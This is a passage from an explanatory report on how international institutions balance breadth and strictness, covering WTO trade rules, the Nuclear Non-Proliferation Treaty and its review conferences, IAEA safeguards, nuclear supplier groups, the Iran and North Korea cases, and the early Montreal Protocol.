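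The researchers blame consensus decision-making. Under the GATT, a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. The WTO ended that practice, but any member can still block the appointment of judges to its appeals body, which needs three to hear a case. The United States did so repeatedly, and by December 2019 only one judge was left. Consensus can therefore cripple enforcement. The case is weaker evidence about the effect of a large membership, since the United States was a founding member and could have done the same in a much smaller organisation.

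The results also depend on the method. When the analysis includes pairs of countries with little or no trade and uses a different estimation technique, the GATT has no detectable effect at any membership size. With looser controls, and counting countries that took part without formally joining, the ten-member GATT more than doubles trade, and the gain later shrinks but doesn't disappear. The WTO's gain fades with all three methods.

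Membership grew as the institutions aged, so the decline might reflect their age. The published version of Bearce and Eldredge's *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* adjusts for age. The decline remains in both institutions, though the adjustment makes it steeper for the GATT and gentler for the WTO.

Even if the decline is real, a smaller gain per pair can add up to more trade in total, because ten members make 45 pairs and forty make 780. On the main estimates, the gain per pair with forty members is a little over half the gain with ten. Which group adds more trade depends on how much the new pairs trade, but the larger group could easily add more unless the gain per pair has disappeared.

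The trade rules became stricter as membership grew. Bagwell, Bown and Staiger (2016) point out that eight rounds of negotiation reduced average industrial tariffs to below 4 percent while membership rose from 23 to 161, although the ninth round stalled. Bearce and colleagues accept that the rules became stricter on paper, but argue that governments replaced tariffs with other barriers, which members could not agree to prohibit.

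Smaller trade agreements seem to increase trade more than the GATT or WTO. In a preferential trade agreement, two or more countries lower barriers for each other but not for everyone else. In the main estimates, members of such an agreement trade about 50 percent more with each other, compared with average gains of about 7 percent for the GATT and 15 percent for the WTO. With the looser controls, the GATT and WTO together have a much larger effect than the smaller agreements. If the main estimates are right, countries that wanted freer trade than the WTO could agree on may have turned to smaller groups, as Bearce and colleagues suggest. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati argues instead that the smaller agreements weaken the WTO.

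Trade agreements with more founding members don't necessarily start out shallower, despite the gap between small and large agreements. Bearce and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Slapin and Gray that found little sign of a trade-off between membership and depth when regional economic organisations were founded. In a sample of agreements on various subjects, Bearce and two co-authors found that those with more members tended to have deeper rules on paper. Dispute settlement also seems to help trade agreements in the same way as environmental treaties. Bernauer and colleagues report that Peter Rosendorff found preferential agreements with dispute settlement "more acceptable to a wider range of countries" than those without it.

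## Unequal duties in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nearly every state belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all but five of its members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. Few treaties are both this broad and this strict. The drafters achieved this by dividing members into two classes with different duties. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would eventually have held every state to the same rules, and it failed within seven months.

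### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. That January the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to find ways to keep atomic energy peaceful. A group of experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up a plan for the American government (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The experts thought inspection would not be enough. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so an inspector who finds one still has to guess what the country's government intends.

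They proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the UN own the uranium mines, the refineries and the dangerous plants. Any government caught running its own would be breaking the agreement, whatever its purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that none would have a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed. Governments could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the experts wrongly believed nobody could use in a bomb.

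Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented an altered version on 14 June 1946 that left more of the mining and refining to private companies. According to the speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the Authority would own or manage every activity "potentially dangerous to world security" and license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working.

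Baruch also wanted to remove the veto over penalties. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five great powers agreed, so any of the five could protect itself. He argued that there would be no time for debate. Once the Authority had plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would consider how to ensure compliance only after that, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

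Each plan would have required the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's began with a survey of the world's uranium, which would have exposed Soviet resources while the United States kept its bombs. The United States could then have abandoned the plan and kept the information, an option that Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, Truman's own Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted both revealed before deciding whether to continue. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

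Much of the debate was about the veto, though it probably mattered less. Wallace pointed out that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond however they chose, even by declaring war, and no Security Council vote would stop them. The Soviet government still had a reason to keep the veto, since most UN members were closer to the United States.

On 31 December 1946, ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Despite its broad support, the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

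Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and historians doubt that he would have accepted any form of international control. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb because the Soviet army in Europe was larger, and they expected their monopoly to last for years, though the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Inspection was also a problem because any scheme open enough to reassure the United States would also have revealed targets for a preventive attack.

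Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy probably wouldn't have helped. Success would have required a much larger change, such as rough military parity between the United States and the Soviet Union or Soviet willingness to accept junior status. They studied a single case, and they acknowledge that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. Papers from Stalin's files complicate their conclusion slightly, because in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Wilson Center's account describes this as a way to look reasonable, not as evidence that he wanted an agreement.

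### The exchange of 1968

By October 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons. The 1968 treaty accepted these five arsenals and was meant to keep other countries from building their own.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five nuclear-weapon states | They may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them. |
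| II | All other members | They may not receive, make or seek help in making nuclear weapons. |
| III | All other members, and exporters | Members without weapons accept safeguards on all their civilian nuclear material. Exports to states without weapons must also be under safeguards. |
| IV | All members | Every member may develop civilian nuclear energy, and those able to help others should do so. |
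| V | The five | They share any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, an idea that governments have since abandoned. |
| VI | All members | They pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. |
| VII | None | Groups of states may ban nuclear weapons from their own regions. |
| VIII | All members | They may hold a conference every five years to review the treaty. |
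| IX | None | A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. |
| X | All members | They may withdraw, and after 25 years they decide how long the treaty should last. |

Article IX permanently limits nuclear-weapon status to states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal.

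The duties also differ in how much they require states to change their behavior. Article I required little of the five, which did not want to give other governments control of their bombs. Article II requires a great deal of a state that would otherwise build a bomb and almost nothing of one that has no reactors. Inspectors check whether members comply with Article II, but nobody checks compliance with Article VI, which sets no deadline or numerical targets.

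In return, states without weapons got help with civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. Suppliers can withhold this help from states outside the treaty, which makes it an excludable benefit. *A Broken Bargain?*, published by the security think tank BASIC, adds a third reason to join: members without weapons gain from each other's restraint. Suppose two rivals would each prefer to do without the bomb but would build one if the other did. If both join and accept inspection, neither has to arm out of fear. A state that stays out may lose the benefits of others' restraint because its neighbours may start to arm, whereas in Barrett's model of free riding it would keep them all.

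The same reasoning helps explain why India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, because each valued nuclear weapons more than the restraint of distant states. India called the treaty's division of states into two classes discriminatory, and it also had a nuclear-armed neighbour in China. Pakistan refused to join unless India did. Israel was surrounded by hostile states when the treaty opened for signature, and it has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

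The arrangement resembles the separate limits in Gilligan's model, but in the model even the most reluctant state had to cut its pollution, whereas the 1968 treaty did not limit the size of the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states.

Membership grew slowly at first. South Africa joined only in 1991, after secretly building and then dismantling six nuclear bombs, and France and China joined in 1992. The UN now counts 191 treaty members. Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counts 190, probably because he excludes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

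In 1995 the members had to decide under Article X whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for fixed periods. They extended it indefinitely without a vote, and also adopted principles on disarmament, a stronger review process and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The states without nuclear weapons gave up their best bargaining tool, the threat to let the treaty lapse, in exchange for political promises. If they had extended the treaty for only another 25 years, the five nuclear-weapon states would have had to persuade them again in 2020.

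### Whether it slowed the spread of weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, up from four at the time. Today there are nine: the five recognised by the treaty, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that campaigns to reduce nuclear risks, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states.

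The comparison is weaker than it looks because forecasts like Kennedy's were based largely on how many countries could build a bomb, and many of those countries may never have wanted one. The United States and the Soviet Union also both restrained other countries, by protecting allies that might otherwise have armed and by pressuring governments that tried. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and dropped its weapons programme soon afterwards, but under heavy American pressure.

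A better argument starts from what members have done. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, and that only North Korea has left. It suggests two ways the treaty could limit the spread of weapons. Inspections tell governments what their neighbours are doing, which makes cheating riskier. The treaty can also help domestic opponents of a bomb programme, such as a finance ministry that objects to the expense, because they can cite the country's legal commitment.

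The objection is that the states that joined had no interest in nuclear weapons anyway. Sweden had explored building a bomb but had largely given up the idea by the time it signed in 1968, and South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining. In such cases, joining may reflect a decision the government had already made. Von Stein found this selection problem in research on other treaties.

Statistical studies have not settled whether the treaty reduces proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reproduces Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's summary of 13 quantitative studies to show how much the results vary. Fuhrmann and Lupu's own 2016 study, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, addressed the selection problem by estimating each state's underlying preferences from the treaties it had ratified. After allowing for those preferences, the study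 found that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were still less likely than non-members to pursue nuclear weapons.

That is better evidence than a simple comparison of members and non-members, but it has limits. A lasting attitude is easier to infer from a state's treaty record than a sudden change of mind like South Africa's, which could lead a government both to disarm and to join. Few states remain outside the treaty for comparison, and only ten states, including South Africa, have ever built nuclear weapons. If the treaty makes exporters more careful with everyone, it also hinders non-members, so comparing the two groups will understate its effect.

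The evidence suggests that the treaty helped but doesn't show how much. It probably mattered most to governments that had some interest in a bomb but were undecided. A state determined to have one, like Pakistan, could legally stay out.

### The promise to disarm

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. In January 2025 it had 12,241, according to SIPRI estimates in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The Non-Proliferation Treaty's five nuclear-weapon states can claim this as major progress towards disarmament, but most of the reduction came when the Cold War ended and Washington and Moscow cut their stockpiles, partly through bilateral treaties. Decisions by the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members as a group contributed little.

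States without weapons complain that they have kept their side of the exchange while the five are modernising their arsenals. The International Court of Justice supported their legal position in a non-binding 1996 opinion, which said that Article VI obliges states to bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion as well as to hold them. In 2000 the five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and in 2010 the members agreed on a 64-action plan. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, describes support for the treaty as strong in rhetoric and weak in follow-through. BASIC criticises governments for increasingly treating the parts of the bargain as separate duties, so that failure on one has no consequences for the others.

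The states without nuclear weapons can do little about these unequal duties. Their only strong sanction is to leave the treaty or threaten to, but if many left, they would be the first to face newly armed neighbours. Many of them instead negotiated a separate treaty in 2017 that bans nuclear weapons outright.

Treaties between the two largest nuclear powers did set numerical limits and provide for inspections. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, meaning those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. Ballawar (2026) notes in *Slow Drift Towards Catastrophe* that the expiry left the two countries' strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since the early 1970s. Neither country now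 has a treaty right to inspect the other's strategic forces.

A replacement would be harder to negotiate if it had to include China, whose arsenal Ballawar says is growing faster than any other. SIPRI estimated that in January 2025 China had about 600 warheads and the United States and Russia had more than 5,000 each. An equal ceiling for all three would either permit a very large Chinese build-up or require the other two to give up most of their warheads. Unequal ceilings would avoid that choice, as unequal duties did in 1968, but China would have to accept a lower ceiling than the other two.

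### Review conferences without agreement

Members review the treaty about every five years and adopt their conclusions by consensus. They last agreed on a final document in 2010, according to Jiji Press's *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* identifies the immediate cause of each failure since then.

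| Conference | Who objected | What the dispute was about |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | United States | A proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | Russia | References to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant |
| 2026 | Iran, with the United States on the other side | Criticism of Iran, and the removal of text condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites |

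At the 2026 conference in New York, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four versions of the document over four weeks. He said he had wanted "to make everyone equally unhappy". According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), later versions dropped a call for a successor to New START, criticism of growing arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. That principle had been central to how states without nuclear weapons understood the 1995 decision.

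Other passages were cut because particular governments disliked them. Sethi and Samudra (2026), writing for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, traced two of these through successive drafts. A paragraph on nuclear sharing, in which a nuclear-armed state extends its nuclear arrangements to allies, was reduced to a non-committal phrase in the third revision and removed by the fourth. France had announced closer nuclear cooperation with eight European partners less than two months before the conference opened. Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea tried to keep a call for North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons, but it was removed after Russia objected.

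On 22 May the president announced that he would not put the fourth version to the conference. That version still contained a disputed, bracketed line that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the text and blamed Iran. The United States then tried to save the paragraphs on improving the review process by having them adopted separately. Japan supported the idea, but Russia and China opposed it, according to the United Nations, and the president found no consensus.

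Analysts disagree about how far the dispute over Iran caused the failure. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) identifies the Iran conflict as the main cause. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue caused the deadlock in all three years, and he thinks the conferences should stop concentrating on such issues. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, argues that blaming Iran hides the shortcomings of the draft itself. The deletions support Wan, since much of the content on disarmament was gone before Iran and the United States reached their final impasse. Removing regional issues from the agenda might have produced an agreement, but it would have had fairly little substance.

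These failures do not change the members' duties. The 1995 decision keeps the treaty in force without any further vote, and the UN's Izumi Nakamitsu stressed after the conference that its legal obligations remain. She also warned the five nuclear-weapon states not to assume that others would keep their promises if the five broke theirs. So far, no large group of states has abandoned its promises in response. Six months after the conference, Khotcholava (2026) still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and civilian nuclear energy. The next review is due in 2031.

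## Nuclear inspections and supplier groups

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no inspectors, court or penalties of its own. Its last three review conferences ended without agreement, but inspections continued because the treaty leaves them to the IAEA, where a board of 35 governments judges whether states comply. Governments that export nuclear technology meet separately to decide what they will sell and on what terms. Much of the treaty's effect depends on these smaller groups, which can act without the consent of all its members.

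### How safeguards work

Safeguards are older than the treaty. NTI traces them to the 1950s, when they applied to particular projects and sales, such as those under the American "Atoms for Peace" programme. Under the treaty, each member without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

The state first declares what nuclear material it has, in what form and where, and gives the agency the design of each facility. Inspectors compare the declaration with plant records and their own measurements. The state must then report changes.

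Each plant then keeps accounts of its material. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 190, it should have 510 left. If a count finds 507, 3 kilograms are missing on paper. Somebody may have taken them, but plutonium also sticks to pipes, and no measurement is exact. The uncertainty grows with the size of the plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 percent, accounting alone can't rule out a loss of 80 kilograms.

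Seals and cameras make up for some of this uncertainty. Inspectors can seal a drum after measuring it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, they don't have to measure the drum again. Cameras record places such as spent-fuel ponds between visits. In 2025 the agency verified more than 24,000 seals, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and made nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

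How often inspectors visit depends largely on what the IAEA calls a significant quantity, roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb can't be excluded. Moore (2025) sets out the amounts in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. For uranium, they are based only on the mass of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share.

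| Material | Significant quantity | Time within which the IAEA aims to detect a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month if separated, three months if still in spent fuel |
| Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month if unused |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The amounts are larger than what a finished bomb contains because they allow for material lost during processing. The Nagasaki bomb used about 6 kilograms of plutonium. The time limits roughly reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Converting separated plutonium could take days or weeks, while low-enriched uranium would first need further enrichment.

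Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses a threshold of 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Adopting it would require the IAEA, which is already short of money, to inspect about twice as often, so the choice of threshold is political as well as technical.

When inspectors find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who takes it to the Board of Governors. The board can call on the state to correct the problem and must report non-compliance to the Security Council. The board decides by majority vote, so the accused state can't block a finding as it could at a review conference. But it can do little more than suspend the agency's help. Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every state, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

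Those five are also the treaty's nuclear-weapon states. They have no duty to accept safeguards, but all have volunteered to let the IAEA inspect selected civilian sites, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969. Inspectors visited its declared reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and reported nothing wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had never had reason to enter.

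The inspectors had mostly checked whether Iraq's declaration was accurate and had few means of finding out whether it was complete. According to NTI, South Africa's disclosure of its dismantled bombs and North Korea's failure to declare its material accurately also exposed this weakness in the early 1990s.

In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can add to their existing one. A state that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, its fuel research and its factories for specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust, since a few particles may show that somebody has enriched uranium there.

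If the agency finds no sign of undeclared material, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Without a protocol, the agency can conclude only that the material the state declared is in peaceful use.

By the IAEA's count, 144 states had an additional protocol in force by June 2025, including 138 with comprehensive safeguards agreements. The EU reports that Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026 and that 75 states have a broader conclusion. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* lists 70 for 2018. The IAEA was still evaluating another 63 states in 2026, so a protocol can be in force for years before the IAEA reaches a broader conclusion.

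The Additional Protocol can strengthen inspections without driving states out of the treaty, because they can refuse the new duties and remain members. But a state with something to hide can also refuse. Brazil and Egypt have long declined to sign, partly because they object to more inspections while the five nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals.

Some states with very little nuclear material have a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the inspection rules. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the original version was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter text. According to the IAEA, fifteen states still had the old version at the end of 2024, and the agency no longer draws conclusions about them. Saudi Arabia gave up its protocol that year.

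### The supplier groups

The treaty requires safeguards on exports of nuclear material and of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, but doesn't list the equipment. In 1971 a group of exporting countries began drawing up a list. The group became known as the Zangger Committee after its Swiss chairman, Claude Zangger. In 1974 it published its "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards.

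India's nuclear test in May 1974 used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, which showed exporters how easily a civilian sale could contribute to a bomb. France, a major exporter, had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so was not in the Zangger Committee. In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

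The group published its guidelines in 1978. They covered much the same goods as the trigger list, but also asked sellers to require protection against theft, control re-exports and show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. Members then held no full meetings until 1991, when they met because Iraq had bought machine tools and other ordinary industrial goods abroad for its weapons programme. No nuclear export list covered these goods, so in 1992 the group adopted a second list for such dual-use goods.

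| | Zangger Committee | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 1971 | 1975 |
| Members | 39 | 48 |
| Goods covered | Nuclear material and specialised equipment | The same, and dual-use goods since 1992 |
| Main condition of sale to states without nuclear weapons | Safeguards on what is sold | Since 1992, safeguards on all the buyer's nuclear material |
| Decisions | Consensus | Consensus |
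| Legal force | Members apply the rules through their own export laws | Members apply the rules through their own export laws |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 condition made civilian nuclear trade a stronger reason to accept full inspection. Before then, a state could keep a secret or military programme and still buy a reactor, as long as that reactor was under safeguards. Afterwards it had to put all its nuclear activities under inspection. Members also tell each other when they refuse a dual-use sale, so that a buyer can't simply go to another seller. In 2011 the group made the Additional Protocol a general condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, with an alternative that suited Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other. This gave states a reason to accept a protocol that the IAEA couldn't impose.

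### The exemption for India

India could not meet the 1992 condition without giving up its weapons. The United States wanted to sell India nuclear technology and asked the suppliers for an exception. India agreed to separate its civilian sites from its military ones, place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, and sign an additional protocol. It also repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons.

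Under the consensus rule, any member could have blocked the exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted, but they gave way under heavy American pressure, and the group approved the exemption on 6 September 2008.

Supporters of India's exemption argued that it would bring more of the country's reactors under inspection, which it did. Critics replied that India was receiving the main civilian benefit of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without joining it, and that imported fuel would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs. The exemption also made it harder to refuse other countries. China later built more reactors in Pakistan, which had no exemption, saying that an older agreement covered them.

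India later applied to join the group itself. China has blocked this since 2016, arguing that members should belong to the treaty.

### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but didn't let the IAEA verify its material until 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in 1990. The agency's analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions, so it probably had more than it admitted. Inspectors found the discrepancy within months, even though the declared amount was about a ninetieth of a significant quantity.

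In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding waste from the undeclared work. North Korea refused, and in March it gave three months' notice of withdrawal. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which urged it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

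That agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required notice in 1993. It tested a bomb in 2006. Other members never settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

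Inspectors can therefore detect a violation without anyone stopping it. The board's referrals have had very different results:

| Year | State | Response of the Security Council |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Iraq | It condemned the violations and enforced disarmament after the Gulf War. |
| 1993 | North Korea | It urged North Korea to stay in the treaty. |
| 2003 | North Korea | It imposed no penalty until after the 2006 test. |
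| 2006 | Iran | It ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, then imposed sanctions. |
| 2011 | Syria | It took no action. |
| 2026 | Iran | Russia and China opposed the referral, which makes action unlikely. |

The board also reported Romania in 1992 and Libya in 2004, but both governments had helped expose the violations and little was left to enforce. In the contested cases, the Council acted forcefully only when no permanent member was willing to protect the state.

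### Iran since 2025

Sanctions helped bring Iran to a 2015 agreement with six powers that limited its uranium enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The negotiators expected a permanent member of the Security Council to veto new sanctions if Iran broke the deal, so they reversed the usual procedure. If a participant complained, sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to stop their return. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later went far beyond its limits. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

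By then inspectors had lost access to Iran's main sites. On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared material. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month, according to its November 2026 report, as reproduced in Tabnak's *Text of Rafael Grossi's Report to the Board of Governors and the Security Council* (2026). In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA (2026) replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared that agreement void in November.

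Before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*). At 60 percent, that contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency's accounting produced a precise figure for the stockpile, but it does not show where the uranium is now.

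A second war began in February 2026. An interim accord between Iran and the United States followed in June, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said it required inspections. An Iranian deputy foreign minister had said two days earlier that Iran had no plans to allow them. On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

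In November the agency reported that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). This doesn't show that Iran has diverted any. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany said there was no technical reason to keep them out of the other sites. Iran's ambassador had told the board in September that the strikes made safe access impossible. By November Iran was also refusing to discuss monitoring while under threat of attack, though it said it would resume its obligations when conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026).

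A senior Iranian lawmaker said on 23 November that parliament has bills ready for leaving the treaty, but that they await a decision by the state's leadership (TASS, *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). If Iran left, its comprehensive safeguards agreement would also end. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's declared sites while they were under safeguards, which may make other governments less willing to accept inspection. But the board had found Iran in breach before the bombing started, so Iran is a poor example of what happens to states that comply.

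### Scarce material and few sellers

Inspectors and exporters had the most control where a bomb depended on a scarce, measurable material that came through a few suppliers. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to make, and for decades only a few countries could supply the technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes how researchers who propose similar controls on advanced AI chips are looking for a comparable choke point.

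Export controls were weaker against states that needed little from the main suppliers. North Korea had its own uranium and based its plutonium reactor on a public British design from the 1950s. Iraq's secret programme relied heavily on an enrichment method that the United States had used during the Second World War and later declassified.

In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistan got around export controls by buying many of the parts separately from European companies. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and had parts made in Malaysia, which was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Centrifuge plants are smaller than older enrichment plants and use less electricity, so they are easier to hide.

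But buying parts didn't guarantee a bomb. Libya got centrifuges from Khan's network but had not managed to run an enrichment plant by the time it gave up the programme in 2003. Export controls probably also delayed other programmes by forcing buyers to use middlemen or make difficult parts themselves, though nobody can say by how much.

In 2004, after Khan's network became public, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports that could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Supplier groups had developed this duty among themselves, and the resolution extended it to all UN members without requiring each government to ratify a treaty. Governments still have to write the laws and staff the customs posts, and many have been slow to do so.

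## Trade bans and payments in the ozone treaty

Like the nuclear suppliers, the members of the Montreal Protocol used trade to give outsiders a reason to accept the rules. The richer members also paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. The treaty entered into force in January 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together consumed 82 percent of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), according to figures Gilligan cites. By 2009 every UN member state had joined, and the rules had become much stricter.

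### Stricter rules as membership grew

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning sharply each spring, as NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) recounts. When governments signed the protocol two years later, researchers had not yet established that CFCs caused the thinning, and the first limits were modest. Members tightened them as the evidence improved.

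| Meeting | Main change |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Industrialised countries agree to halve CFC use by 1999. |
| London, 1990 | They agree to end it by 2000, and to help pay developing countries' costs. |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | They bring the date forward to 1996. Members add limits on HCFCs, a milder substitute for CFCs. |
| Montreal, 2007 | Developing countries agree to end most HCFC use by 2030 instead of 2040. |
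| Kigali, 2016 | Members agree to cut HFCs, which replaced both, by 80 to 85 percent. |

In the voting model, each reluctant member loosens the rule for everyone. Under the ozone treaty, newcomers had separate deadlines, so the early members didn't have to relax their own.

### Why reluctant states joined

The treaty could take effect only once countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, which reassured governments that were wary of ratifying early. The United States and the European Community each used roughly 30 percent, so if either had stayed out, nearly every other country would have had to join first. The threshold also ensured that members would control most of the market by the time their trade bans began.

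Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and to stop exporting to them from 1993. From 1993 they also stopped importing non-members' refrigerators, car air conditioners and other products that contained the chemicals. They considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, but decided this was impractical. Non-members could avoid the bans by showing that they followed the treaty's limits.

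A country that made refrigerators for export but bought its CFCs abroad would have lost its main suppliers and many of its customers by staying outside the treaty. The bans did members little harm, because they were giving up the chemicals anyway and their own producers were glad to lose competitors. That made the threat easier to believe than most threats of trade sanctions.

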